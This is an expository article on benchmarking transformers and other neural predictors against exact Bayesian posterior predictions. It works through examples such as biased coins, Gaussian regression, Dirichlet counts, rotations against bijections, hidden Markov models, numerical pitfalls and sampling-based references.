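# Benchmarking neural predictors against exact Bayesian posteriors

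## What a comparison with the exact posterior tests

To benchmark a neural predictor against an exact Bayesian posterior, researchers compute the best prediction that the available information allows for each input and measure how far the network's prediction is from it. The method needs artificial data. A researcher chooses a probability distribution over hidden quantities, generates training sequences from it and trains a network to predict each next item. Since the researcher knows the distribution, Bayes' rule gives the ideal prediction for any sequence the network receives. Researchers use the method mainly to study in-context learning, in which a network learns a new task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. They also use it to check networks that serve as fast substitutes for slow Bayesian calculations.

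### The set-up and its origins

For each training sequence, the researcher draws a *task* from a fixed distribution, the *training prior*, and uses it to generate observations. The task is a hidden quantity, such as the bias of a coin or the coefficients of a linear regression. The network receives the observations one at a time and predicts the next after each. The observations it has received so far from the current task are its *context*; it never receives the task itself. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) describes the training loop in four steps: reset the network's memory, sample a task, generate data from it, and take a gradient step that lowers the prediction error. After training, the researcher freezes the weights, draws more tasks and records the network's predictions on contexts from them. Because the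 weights are fixed, any improvement in the predictions over a context must come from the observations in it.

The argument behind the method comes from *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, by Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind. The paper analysed meta-learning, which trains a system on many tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. It showed that such training has the Bayesian prediction as its target, and illustrated this with a recurrent network of 20 memory cells that predicted coin tosses. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, by Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), tested the claim on ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks with known optimal solutions, and found the networks' behaviour almost indistinguishable from the optimum. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, by Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), turned the argument into a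 tool. Its prior-data fitted networks are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, that take a whole data set as context and return a predictive distribution for a new point in a single pass. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, by Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), examined which classes of function a transformer can learn from examples in its input. Each prompt used a new random function, and for linear functions of 20 variables the paper compared the transformer with least squares, the optimal method for that problem. After 20 examples, when least squares is exact, the transformer's normalised squared error was 0.02; after 40 it was 0.0006. Recall of training tasks could not explain this, because even the best match among the 32 million coefficient vectors used in training would have left an error of about 0.2.

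### A coin with an unknown bias

A coin's bias θ, the probability of a one, is drawn from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. In an example from *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026), the context is 32 tosses with 5 ones and 27 zeros. What probability should a predictor give that the next toss is a one?

The *likelihood* is the probability of the context for a given task, here θ⁵(1 − θ)²⁷. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that it integrates to one. The result is the *posterior*, the distribution over tasks after the context has come in:

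p(θ | context) ∝ 1 × θ⁵(1 − θ)²⁷

This is the Beta(6, 28) distribution. (A Beta(a, b) distribution has a density proportional to θ^(a−1) (1 − θ)^(b−1), and the uniform prior is Beta(1, 1).) It peaks at 5/32, or 0.156, the observed share of ones. Its standard deviation is 0.064, so the bias is still quite uncertain.

The *posterior predictive* is the distribution of the next observation, averaged over the posterior. Each possible bias contributes its own prediction, weighted by its posterior probability. For a coin, the average is simply the posterior mean:

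P(next toss is a one | context) = 6/34 ≈ 0.176

The general rule is (ones + 1)/(tosses + 2), which Genewein and colleagues call the Laplace predictor. It gives one half before any toss and approaches the observed frequency of ones as tosses accumulate.

The *reference predictor* is a procedure that returns the posterior predictive for every context, given a stated prior and likelihood. For the coin it is a one-line formula; other tasks need longer calculations or sampling. The prior is part of the reference, so changing it can change the correct prediction for the same tosses. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained one network on coins with uniformly distributed biases and another on coins whose bias was either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. After 5 ones in 32 tosses, the correct prediction under the uniform prior is 0.176. Under the two-coin prior, the odds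 are more than ten trillion to one that the coin's bias is 0.2, so the correct prediction is almost exactly 0.2 and a network that answered 0.176 would be wrong.

### Why training aims at the Bayesian prediction

The training data already reflect Bayes' rule, so the network does not have to be given it. Under the uniform prior, every count of ones from 0 to 32 is equally likely in the first 32 tosses, so one training sequence in 33 has exactly 5 ones. The biases behind these sequences follow the Beta(6, 28) distribution, and 6 in 34 of them continue with a one. A network that fits the frequencies in its training data will therefore fit the posterior predictive, even though the bias never appears in the data. Ortega and colleagues describe the samples as implicitly filtered by Bayes' rule.

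The proof takes a few lines. Write c for the context, y for the next observation, p(y | c) for the posterior predictive and q(y | c) for the network's prediction. The usual training objective is the log loss, −log q(y | c), which is small when the network gave a high probability to what then happened. The task does not appear in it. Averaging over training data thus amounts to averaging over contexts and, for each context, over outcomes y with probabilities p(y | c). For one context the expected loss is

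−Σ p(y | c) log q(y | c) = −Σ p(y | c) log p(y | c) + Σ p(y | c) log [p(y | c) / q(y | c)]

where the sums run over the possible outcomes. The first term on the right is the entropy of the posterior predictive, and no change to the network affects it. The second is the *KL divergence* from p to q, the expected extra log loss from predicting with q when outcomes follow p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p are the same distribution. The loss is therefore lowest when q(y | c) = p(y | c) for every context that can occur.

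Averaged over contexts, the entropy term is the *Bayes risk*, the lowest expected loss any predictor can reach when tasks come from the stated prior. The KL term is the *gap to Bayes*, the network's expected loss minus the reference predictor's. In the coin example, the reference prediction of 6/34 has an expected log loss of 0.6723 bits on the next toss. Predicting the raw frequency of 5/32 instead gives an expected loss of 0.6745 bits, a gap of 0.0022 bits. Networks can get much closer to the reference. Feder and Urbanke measured an average KL divergence of about 0.000012 bits for their transformer on uniform-prior coins.

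Many regression experiments use squared error in place of log loss. The network then outputs a single number f(c). If m(c) is the mean of the posterior predictive, the expected loss for one context again splits in two:

E[(y − f(c))² | c] = Var(y | c) + (m(c) − f(c))²

The cross term vanishes because y − m(c) averages to zero, so the best output is the mean m(c). *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) uses this mean as the reference for its regression transformers. For a coin, the mean is the probability of a one, which determines the whole distribution. In regression, two predictive distributions can have the same mean but differ in spread or shape, and training on squared error does not teach the network to distinguish them. Aswadi and colleagues wanted the full distribution, so they divided the output range into 256 bins and trained with log loss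 instead.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof identifies the function with the lowest expected loss among all possible functions. It applies to a trained network only if the data are unlimited, the architecture can represent that function, and the optimiser finds it. Genewein and colleagues state the last two conditions explicitly, and Müller and colleagues claim that the network equals the posterior predictive only if some setting of its weights produces that distribution.

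The data condition fails even for coins. Feder and Urbanke trained each coin model on 1.28 million sequences. About 39,000 of these would have 5 ones in the first 32 tosses, but such tosses have 201,376 possible orders, so most of the orders never came up in training. The network's output on those depends on how it generalises. To match the exact posterior, it has to treat all the orders alike, and the proof doesn't guarantee that it will. Ortega and colleagues limit their claim to the more probable sequences and warn that accuracy on sequences longer than those in training depends on the network's ability to generalise.

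Architecture matters as much. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) trained several kinds of network with the same loss on hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes at random and emits a symbol at each step. It compared the entropy of each network's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, with the exact value. A transformer was off by 0.000075 bits on average. A plain feed-forward network with almost the same number of parameters was off by 0.41 bits, although the proof applies to both. Using a transformer does not guarantee a close match either, since a second one of nearly the same size, not tuned to the task, was off by 0.049 bits.

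A network can also stop well short of the optimum and improve with more resources. In one of Feder and Urbanke's harder problems, each of 16 symbols stands for a pair of hidden coordinates, and the code that links symbols to pairs changes from sequence to sequence. They report *regret*, the expected extra loss compared with a predictor that is given the task. The reference predictor must infer the task from the context, so it has some regret too, 0.038 bits after 1,024 symbols. Two-layer transformers had 0.143 and 0.134 bits, slightly worse than the 0.124 bits of a Bayesian method that ignores the hidden pairs. Eight-layer transformers with four times as many training sequences reached 0.040 bits. Model size, amount of training and learning-rate schedule all changed together, so the experiment does not show which change reduced the regret.

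How closely a given network matches the exact posterior therefore has to be measured. The proof does not cover how much a close match implies about the network's inner workings, or whether it justifies calling the network "Bayesian".

### Uncertainty about tasks and uncertainty about weights

The posterior in these comparisons describes uncertainty about the task behind the current context. After 32 tosses, for example, Beta(6, 28) describes what remains uncertain about the coin, while the network still has the same single set of weights as before the first toss. In deep learning, "Bayesian" often refers instead to a network with a prior over its own weights. The training set updates that prior to a posterior, and the user predicts by averaging over many versions of the network. Agarwal and colleagues make this distinction explicit and say that they claim no posterior over weights.

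A posterior over tasks can look like a posterior over the predictor's weights when the tasks are themselves neural networks. Müller and colleagues, for example, generated data sets from small networks with random weights and trained a transformer to predict the missing labels. The posterior over tasks is then a posterior over the weights of the small network that generated the data. The transformer still has fixed weights and no posterior over them.

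### Why natural text cannot serve

A language model also trains with log loss on sequences from many sources, and the proof applies to it in a sense. The loss is lowest when the model reproduces the true distribution of the next word given the text so far. But nobody can compute that distribution, because that would require a list of the hidden quantities that generate text, the prior over them, and the probability of every passage under each. Genewein and colleagues describe the training distribution of frontier models as unknown, rich and complex, and for that reason limited their own experiments to coin tosses. Agarwal and colleagues say that large models are too entangled with their training data for anyone to separate inference from memorisation.

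If a network's loss on the next toss in the coin example is 0.70 bits, 0.67 bits of that is the Bayes risk, which is unavoidable, and the other 0.03 is the network's own error. A language model's loss on a page of text also combines unavoidable loss with the model's own error, but nobody knows how much each contributes, because the Bayes risk can't be calculated without the prior.

Researchers still disagree about how widely the Bayesian account applies. Genewein and colleagues expect models to come closer to the Bayesian ideal as they improve, though they list limited data, imperfect optimisation and unfamiliar inputs among the reasons a model may fall short. Feder and Urbanke, however, argue that there is no Bayesian predictor for the network to approximate when the training data are not fresh draws from a stable class of sources. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian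 Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021), an influential paper, proposes that a language model infers a hidden concept shared by the examples in its prompt. Xie and colleagues also had to generate a small synthetic data set for their experiments, in place of the messy text on which large models train.

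## Exact reference predictions from formulas, finite sums and recursions

The coin's reference predictor is one line long because the posterior for a coin is always a Beta distribution, so a new toss changes only two numbers. Few of the tasks researchers train networks on are that simple, but many allow an exact reference. Sometimes the prior and likelihood combine into a formula, as they do for the coin. Sometimes the tasks are few enough, or regular enough, to sum over. For some sequences, a program can build up the sum one observation at a time. In all these cases, the only error is numerical rounding.

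### Linear regression with Gaussian weights

A prior is *conjugate* to a likelihood when the posterior always belongs to the same family of distributions as the prior. After the coin, the most common conjugate task in this research is linear regression. The task is a vector w of D weights. Each example has an input x, also a vector of D numbers, and an output y = wᵀx + ε, where wᵀx is the weighted sum of the inputs and ε is normal noise with mean 0 and variance σ². The prior draws each weight independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ².

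Stack the inputs of k examples as the rows of a matrix X and their outputs in a vector y. Up to a constant, the logarithm of prior times likelihood is

−‖y − Xw‖² / (2σ²) − ‖w‖² / (2τ²)

This expression is quadratic in w, and a density whose logarithm is quadratic is a normal density. Write A = XᵀX/σ² + I/τ² and b = Xᵀy/σ², where I is the identity matrix. Completing the square turns the expression into −½(w − A⁻¹b)ᵀA(w − A⁻¹b) plus a constant. The posterior is therefore normal with covariance A⁻¹ and mean A⁻¹b, or, after multiplying through by σ²,

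ŵ = (XᵀX + (σ²/τ²) I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The output for a new input x* is wᵀx* plus fresh noise. Its posterior predictive is normal, with mean ŵᵀx* and variance σ² + x*ᵀA⁻¹x*. As the context grows, x*ᵀA⁻¹x* shrinks because the examples determine the weights more precisely, but σ² remains. With a single weight, τ² = 1, σ² = 0.25 and one example (x = 1, y = 2), the posterior mean is 2/1.25 = 1.6. The posterior variance is 0.2, so the next output at x = 1 has mean 1.6 and variance 0.45.

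The formula for ŵ is also that of ridge regression, which chooses w to minimise ‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖². When λ = σ²/τ², this quantity is the log posterior above multiplied by −2σ². A normal density peaks at its mean, so ridge regression with this penalty returns exactly the posterior mean. A different penalty returns the posterior mean for a different ratio of noise variance to prior variance. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul et al., 2023) uses eight weights of variance 1 and noise of variance 0.25, so its ridge reference has a penalty of 0.25.

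When there is no noise, the penalty shrinks to zero. With fewer examples than weights, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and the posterior mean is the shortest of them. Panwar and colleagues used this minimum-norm solution as the reference for their noiseless regression tasks. If the weights have prior covariance Σ, the reference is instead the exact fit with the smallest wᵀΣ⁻¹w.

Forming XᵀX takes about kD² multiplications and solving the equations takes about D³, which comes to a few thousand operations for eight weights.

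Evaluating a network that outputs a whole distribution requires the reference predictive variance as well as the mean. Agarwal and colleagues trained a transformer on regression with three weights and six examples, and had it assign probabilities to 41 bins between −5 and 5. The reference probability of a bin is the area under the predictive normal curve between the bin's edges. The transformer's average KL divergence from the reference was 0.034 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), against 0.22 for a feed-forward network of similar size. Agarwal and colleagues report that more than 99.9% of the predictive probability lies within the range of the bins. With standard normal weights and inputs, however, about 1.5% of outputs fall outside it, so anyone repeating the comparison has to treat those outputs the same way for the network and the reference.

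### Counts for dice and Markov chains

For a die or any other source with more than two outcomes, the *Dirichlet* distribution takes the place of the Beta. It is a distribution over lists of probabilities p₁, p₂, … that sum to one, with density proportional to the product of the terms pₘ^(αₘ−1). If outcome m has occurred Nₘ times, the likelihood is the product of the terms pₘ^(Nₘ). Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the posterior is again a Dirichlet distribution, with αₘ + Nₘ in place of αₘ. Its mean is the reference prediction:

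P(next is m | context) = (Nₘ + αₘ) / (N + Σα)

Here N is the total number of observations. The α values are called pseudo-counts because they work like observations made before the context began. With two outcomes and both α values equal to 1, the formula is the Laplace predictor. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) uses six-sided dice with every α equal to 1. Under that prior, after ten rolls without a six, the probability that the next roll is a six is 1/16.

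The same rule covers Markov chains, in which the probabilities of the next symbol depend on the current one. Each task is a transition matrix with one row of probabilities for each current symbol. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), an early study of in-context learning on such chains, drew every row independently from a uniform Dirichlet distribution. The likelihood has a separate factor for each row, so the rows stay independent in the posterior, and the reference prediction depends only on the counts of transitions out of the current symbol. In the context A B A C A B A over three symbols, A is followed by B twice, by C once and never by A. The prediction is therefore 1/6 for A (raw frequencies would give zero), 3/6 for B and 2/6 for C.

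*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel et al., 2026) extends the rule to chains in which the next symbol depends on the last k symbols. The table then has one row for every possible string of k symbols, and the reference looks up the row for the current string. Each prediction still takes little compute, but the table grows quickly with k. With ten symbols and k = 3, it has 1,000 rows, and a context of 200 symbols leaves most of them empty. In the paper's experiments, trained transformers matched the rule when each sequence began with a marker token, which can supply the constant pseudo-counts. D'Angelo and colleagues also tried a prior in which strings with the same recent symbols have similar rows, for which no simple formula exists.

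For the count rule to be exact, the first symbol must also carry no information about the matrix, as when it is drawn uniformly. If the researcher instead draws it from the chain's long-run distribution, that symbol is weak evidence about every row at once, and the count rule is only approximate.

### Averages over a finite list of tasks

If the training prior is a list of M tasks, nothing has to be conjugate. The program applies Bayes' rule to every task on the list and averages the tasks' own predictions, each counted according to its posterior probability. For regression with M equally likely weight vectors w₁, …, w_M, Raventós and colleagues write the averaged vector as

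ŵ = Σᵢ vᵢwᵢ, with vᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢᵀxⱼ)² / (2σ²))

Suppose that the only possible weights are 1 and −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the context is a single example with x = 1 and y = 0.5. The squared errors are 0.25 and 2.25, so the weight 1 is e⁴ ≈ 55 times as probable as −1, and the posterior mean is 0.96. Ridge regression, the reference for a standard normal prior, gives 0.4 for the same example. Raventós and colleagues used this difference by training networks on finite weight lists of various lengths and comparing each network with both references.

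A program that keeps a running total of squared errors for each task needs about M × D multiplications per new example, so it can handle lists of tens of thousands of tasks. The method works for any tasks whose likelihood a program can compute, including Yan and colleagues' dice and short computer programs.

### Mixtures of task families

Many training priors have two levels: the researcher first picks a family of tasks and then a task within it. Each family has a *marginal likelihood*, the probability of the context averaged over the family's tasks. Panwar and colleagues derive the reference prediction from it:

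prediction = Σᵢ βᵢ × (prediction of family i), with βᵢ ∝ αᵢ pᵢ(context)

Here αᵢ is the prior probability of family i and pᵢ is its marginal likelihood. For regression with Gaussian weights of mean μᵢ and covariance Σᵢ, the context outputs are jointly normal with mean Xμᵢ and covariance XΣᵢXᵀ + σ²I, so computing pᵢ takes one evaluation of a normal density.

Panwar and colleagues tested the formula on noiseless regression with ten weights. The first weight was 3 in one family and −3 in the other, and the remaining nine were standard normal in both. The transformer's errors nearly matched those of the mixture reference at every context length. The researchers also took the network's predictions at 20 inputs and solved for the weights they implied. These weights were also nearly identical to the reference's.

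The formula also applies to another task from Panwar and colleagues, in which only 3 of 20 weights are non-zero. There are 1,140 ways to choose 3 weights out of 20, and each choice defines a family with Gaussian weights, so a sum of 1,140 terms gives the exact reference. Panwar and colleagues say that the posterior mean appears intractable here and instead use the Lasso, a regression method that favours sparse solutions, as a baseline. The sum does become impractical for larger problems, since 10 non-zero weights out of 40 would require nearly 850 million terms.

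In most regression experiments the inputs come from the same distribution whatever the task, so their probability cancels from the family weights. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, let the average input vary with the task. The new input x* is then evidence about the task before its output is known, and a reference that leaves it out is wrong. Their prior is a mixture of Gaussians, and they prove that the posterior is too. Each example moves the centres of the components and changes their weights.

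*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) shows that uncertainty about the family decays exponentially with the number of examples. Short contexts are therefore best for testing whether a network weighs the families correctly.

### Rotations against all bijections

Summing over tasks one by one can be impossible even when the list is finite. For example, there are 16!, or about 21 trillion, bijections on 16 symbols, which are mappings that send no two symbols to the same symbol. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, obtained an exact reference by counting instead. Their generator picked a rotation, which adds a fixed number c to every symbol modulo 16, with probability one half. Otherwise it picked uniformly from all 16! bijections. The network received input-output pairs, with no input repeated, and had to predict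 the next output.

Suppose the pairs are 3 → 9, 7 → 13 and 12 → 2, which all fit a rotation by 6. One of the 16 rotations produces them, so the marginal likelihood of the rotation family is 1/16. Of the 16! bijections, 13! fit, so the marginal likelihood of the bijection family is 13!/16! = 1/3,360. The ratio of the first marginal likelihood to the second, called the *Bayes factor*, is 210.

The likelihood ratio of the rotation family to the bijections builds up pair by pair. Both families give the first output a probability of 1/16, so the first pair favours neither. That pair fixes the rotation, so the rotation family gives the second output probability 1, while the bijections give it 1/15 because 15 symbols are still unused. The second pair therefore multiplies the ratio by 15, and the third multiplies it by 14.

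Since the families start out equally likely, the posterior probability of a rotation after three pairs is 210/211. Let the next input be 5. A rotation by 6 sends it to 11, while a random bijection is equally likely to send it to any of the 13 unused symbols. The mixture formula gives

P(11) = 210/211 + (1/211) × (1/13) ≈ 0.9956

and about 0.00036 for each of the other 12 unused symbols. Symbols already used as outputs get zero. The entropy of this distribution is 0.056 bits.

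| Consistent pairs | Bayes factor | Probability of the rotation family | Probability of the rotated output | Entropy (bits) | Entropy if only bijections were possible (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.533 | 2.77 | 3.91 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.53 | 3.81 |
| 3 | 210 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.056 | 3.70 |

One pair that doesn't fit lowers the probability of the rotation family to zero, and the prediction becomes uniform over the unused symbols.

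Dalal and colleagues trained a transformer with 2.8 million parameters on this problem and measured how far the entropy of its predictions was from the exact value. When each symbol always stood for the same number, the average error was 0.12 bits, and a model with 152 million parameters reduced it to 0.005. They then relabelled the symbols at random for every sequence and began each sequence with a header that gave their order. The header contains the information needed to undo the relabelling, so the ideal inference is no harder than before. But the smaller model's error rose to 1.28 bits, and a model with 316 million parameters still had an error of 1.17.

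A predictor that handled bijections perfectly but never considered rotations would be off by about 1.27 bits on average. The small network's error is almost the same, which fits the paper's observation that the network had learned only to rule out used symbols.

Further experiments traced the difficulty to combining translation with addition. A network trained only to translate symbols with the header reached 100% accuracy within 1,500 steps. One that had to translate and then add a number reached 18.6% after 150,000 steps, where guessing gives 6.25%. Unfamiliar labels were not the problem, since a relabelling that stayed the same for all sequences gave an error of only 0.009 bits.

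Relational structure caused no such trouble. An involution is a bijection that swaps symbols in pairs, so if a goes to b, b goes to a. To recognise one, the network only has to detect that an input has already appeared as an output, whatever its label. Tests of involutions against all bijections gave errors of 0.011 bits with fixed symbols and 0.009 bits with fresh labels in each sequence. The results held, with errors of 0.077 and 0.076 bits, when Dalal and colleagues replaced the bijections with permutations made up of cycles of three, a family that shares no members with the involutions.

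The networks failed to learn harder arithmetic even with fixed symbols. On maps of the form ax + b modulo 17, the error was 1.11 bits for the small model and 1.12 for one with 25 million parameters. Transformers may still be able to learn such maps. On rotations, the network made no progress for 80,000 steps and then suddenly improved, and it learned about five times faster when training began with mostly rotations. Dalal and colleagues did not try that schedule, or longer training, on the harder maps.

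### Hidden Markov models

In a hidden Markov model with S states, the hidden state changes from s to s′ with probability T(s′ | s) at each step, and the new state emits a symbol o with probability E(o | s′). An exact prediction has to average over all the paths the hidden state may have taken, and with 5 states and 20 steps there are 5²⁰ paths, or about 95 trillion.

The *forward algorithm* avoids listing them. It keeps one number per state, αₜ(s), the posterior probability that the system is now in state s. When symbol oₜ arrives, the algorithm moves these probabilities one step forward with T, multiplies each by the probability of the symbol and rescales them to sum to one:

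αₜ(s) ∝ E(oₜ | s) Σ T(s | s′) αₜ₋₁(s′), summed over s′

The reference prediction for the next symbol follows by one more step of T and E:

P(next is o | context) = Σ αₜ(s) T(s′ | s) E(o | s′), summed over s and s′

The shortcut is exact because the future depends on the past only through the current state. All paths that end in the same state can therefore share one number. With S states, each symbol requires about S² multiplications, so 20 steps with five states take about 500.

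A system has two states, A and B, and stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step. A emits a one with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the system is equally likely to start in either. After observing a one, the probability of A is 0.8. The transition lowers it to 0.74, and observing a second one raises it to 0.919. The probability that the third symbol is also a one is 0.701.

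This calculation needs the values of T and E. When they are unknown and every row has a Dirichlet prior, the count rule would apply to each row if the path were visible. Because the path is hidden, the posterior is a mixture of Dirichlet distributions with one component for each path. Paths that end in the same state can no longer be represented by a single number, because their transition and emission counts may differ. Many paths have identical counts, but the number of distinct count tables still grows as a high power of the context length. Lin and Lee likewise note that the optimal prediction has no closed form in the experiments of Xie and colleagues, which use hidden Markov models with random parameters.

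Researchers avoid the problem by making the parameters available to the network. Agarwal and colleagues drew a new model for every sequence and encoded T and E in a header. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes small transformers trained on a single hidden Markov model, so they can store its parameters in their weights. In both cases, the forward algorithm with the true parameters is the right reference.

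The forward algorithm run with the true parameters is the wrong reference for a network that has to infer them from the symbols. It is given information that the network lacks, so the network's shortfall measures regret relative to an oracle, not the gap to the exact Bayesian prediction. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context* (2025) compares language models with such an oracle and with the Baum–Welch algorithm, which estimates a single set of parameters from the context. Neither reference averages over the posterior. An exact average is possible if the prior is a finite list of hidden Markov models. The program then runs the forward algorithm once for each model and combines the results with the finite-sum formula.

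Recursions can also handle some kinds of uncertainty about the model itself. In a context-tree model, the number of past symbols that matter depends on what those symbols are. With two symbols and a memory of at most five, there are 458,330 such trees. *Bayesian Context Trees* (2020) describes context tree weighting, an algorithm that averages over all of them exactly. Working from the longest strings to the shortest, the algorithm mixes two probabilities for the symbols that followed each string, one from a model that stops there and one from models that look further back. The final mixture is the marginal likelihood of the whole sequence. The predicted probability of a next symbol is the marginal likelihood with that symbol added, divided by the marginal likelihood without it.

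### Numerical traps

Exact formulas can still give wrong numbers on a computer. The most common cause is underflow, where a product of many probabilities becomes too small to store and the computer replaces it with zero. In double precision, the usual 64-bit format, this happens to the probability of any fair-coin sequence longer than 1,074 tosses.

The problem arises much sooner with finite sums. In the regression set-up of Raventós and colleagues, 15 examples from a new task typically give each listed task an exponent near −490. The 32-bit format common in machine learning rounds the exponential of anything below about −104 to zero. All the weights may then be zero, and the program divides zero by zero.

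The remedy is to store logarithms and to subtract the largest one before taking exponentials:

log Σ exp(aᵢ) = a_max + log Σ exp(aᵢ − a_max)

The largest term on the right is exactly 1, so the sum can't underflow to zero, and any term that still underflows is too small to affect the result. This is the *log-sum-exp* method. In the forward algorithm, rescaling at every step also prevents underflow, and the logarithms of the scaling factors add up to the log likelihood of the sequence.

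In regression, the matrix in the ridge formula can be close to singular when the noise is tiny, and inverting it magnifies rounding errors. Solving the linear equations by a stable factorisation is safer. Without any noise, the marginal likelihood can be undefined. In Panwar and colleagues' mixture, only nine weights vary within a family, so the covariance matrix of ten outputs has a determinant of zero and the normal density doesn't exist. By that point only one family fits the data exactly, and the program has to treat this as a special case.

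The reference must also be more precise than the difference it is used to measure. Agarwal and colleagues computed theirs in double precision, about 16 significant digits, which is far finer than the errors they report.

### Checking the reference

A mistake in the reference looks just like a mistake by the network, so the reference needs its own tests. The most direct test is to check it by brute force on a small case. With four symbols, a program can list all 4 rotations and all 24 bijections. After two pairs that fit a rotation, 1 of the 4 rotations and 2 of the 24 bijections remain, which gives a Bayes factor of 3, matching the general formula. For a hidden Markov model with two states, a program can sum over all 1,024 paths of length ten and compare the result with the forward algorithm.

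Such counting reveals an error in a formula published by Dalal and colleagues. For the maps ax + b modulo 17, their formula gives a Bayes factor of 16/17 after two pairs. The correct factor is 1, because exactly 1 of the 272 maps with non-zero a fits any two pairs with different inputs and different outputs, as do 1 in 272 of all bijections. The discrepancy is far too small to explain errors of more than one bit.

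A second, independent implementation, preferably using a different method, helps check cases too large to enumerate. For regression, one program can process all the examples at once and another can update the posterior one example at a time. The two should agree on the variance as well as the mean. In their appendix, Raventós and colleagues leave out a factor of ½ from both terms of the log posterior. This doesn't affect the mean, which is all they use, but the same expression gives half the correct posterior variance. In the one-weight example above, the predictive variance would be 0.35 instead of 0.45.

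Other tests use properties that every correct reference must have. Its probabilities sum to one, and multiplying its predictions along a sequence gives the marginal likelihood of that sequence. Wakayama and Suzuki point out that the order of examples doesn't matter when the examples are independent given the task, so shuffling a regression context should not change the prediction. The shuffling test doesn't apply to Markov chains, where order matters. Renaming the hidden states of a hidden Markov model should also leave the predictions unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues applied this renaming test to their transformer, and its error barely changed.

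The reference must also use the same information as the network. Agarwal and colleagues draw a new starting distribution over the hidden states for each sequence, but the header they describe contains only T and E. A network that isn't given the starting distribution should begin with equal probabilities for all five states, the average under their prior. A forward algorithm that began with the true distribution would have an unfair advantage on the first few symbols.

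Both sides of the comparison must also refer to the same quantity. The paper defines its reference entropy for the next symbol in one place and for the current hidden state in another. In the two-state example above, the next-symbol entropy is 0.88 bits and the hidden-state entropy is 0.40 bits.

Readers can check the reported distances against each other. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and by Pinsker's inequality it is at most √(KL/2) when KL is in nats. For their hidden Markov models, Agarwal and colleagues report an average KL divergence of 0.00011 nats, which implies an average total variation of at most 0.0074. They report 0.018, so the two figures can't both be right if they describe the same predictions.

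A network's expected loss can't fall below the Bayes risk. If its measured loss is lower by more than chance can explain, either the reference contains an error or the network has information that the reference lacks.

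## Reference predictions estimated by sampling

For many priors, the posterior predictive has no closed form and can't be computed with a feasible sum. If each task is a small neural network with random weights, for example, no formula gives the average prediction over all the weights that fit the context. Another prior, the *Gaussian process*, is over functions and makes the outputs at any set of inputs jointly normal. A formula called the kernel sets their covariances, usually so that nearby inputs have similar outputs. With a fixed kernel, the posterior predictive has a closed form much like that of linear regression. But if the kernel's parameters are unknown, such as the length scale over which the function varies, the average prediction over their possible values has no closed form.

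Researchers then estimate the reference by drawing tasks from the posterior and averaging the tasks' predictions. Drawing tasks from the prior instead and weighting them by their likelihood rarely works. For example, if the context determines each of eight standard normal weights to within 0.1, fewer than one prior draw in 600 million will fit.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) takes a random walk through the possible tasks and spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. It needs only the product of prior and likelihood, not the constant that makes the posterior integrate to one. The simplest version is the Metropolis algorithm:

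1. Start from some task w.
2. Propose a new task w′ by adding symmetric random noise to w.
3. Compute r, the prior times likelihood at w′ divided by the same product at w.
4. If r is at least 1, move to w′. Otherwise move with probability r, and if the move fails, record w again.
5. Repeat many times, discard the early part of the walk (the warm-up) and keep the rest as draws.

For the coin with 5 ones in 32 tosses, if the walk is at a bias of 0.20 and the proposal is 0.25, then r = (0.25/0.20)⁵ × (0.75/0.80)²⁷ ≈ 0.53, so the walk accepts the move about half the time. It always accepts the reverse move. Once the walk's distribution matches the posterior, these rules keep it there. If w′ has 0.53 times the posterior probability of w, the walk is at w′ 0.53 times as often as at w, but it accepts every proposal from w′ to w and only a fraction 0.53 of those from w to w′. Moves in the two directions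 are therefore equally frequent.

With many weights, random steps have to be tiny, because most large ones worsen the fit and are rejected. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC) uses the slope of the log posterior to propose more distant points. It treats the current weights as the position of a ball on a surface whose height is the negative log posterior. The program gives the ball a random push, simulates its path in small time steps and proposes the point where the path ends. A perfect simulation would conserve energy and every proposal would be accepted, so the acceptance step only has to correct for numerical error. The no-U-turn sampler (NUTS), a popular variant, stops each path when it begins to double back. Because HMC needs a slope, any discrete part of the task, such as a choice between families, has to be summed over or sampled with a different method.

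Each posterior draw is a complete task with its own prediction for a new input x*. The estimated posterior predictive is the average over S draws:

p̂(y | x*, context) = (1/S) Σ p(y | x*, wₛ)

Only the part of a task that prevents the use of an exact formula needs sampling. For Gaussian processes with unknown kernel parameters, Müller and colleagues sampled the parameters with NUTS, computed the exact predictive distribution for each sample, and averaged these distributions.

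### Why a variational approximation is not a reference

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The researcher picks a convenient family of distributions, often with an independent normal distribution for each weight, and searches for the member closest to the posterior. This is fast, but the result is exact only if the family contains the posterior. Otherwise, drawing more samples from the approximation does not remove the error.

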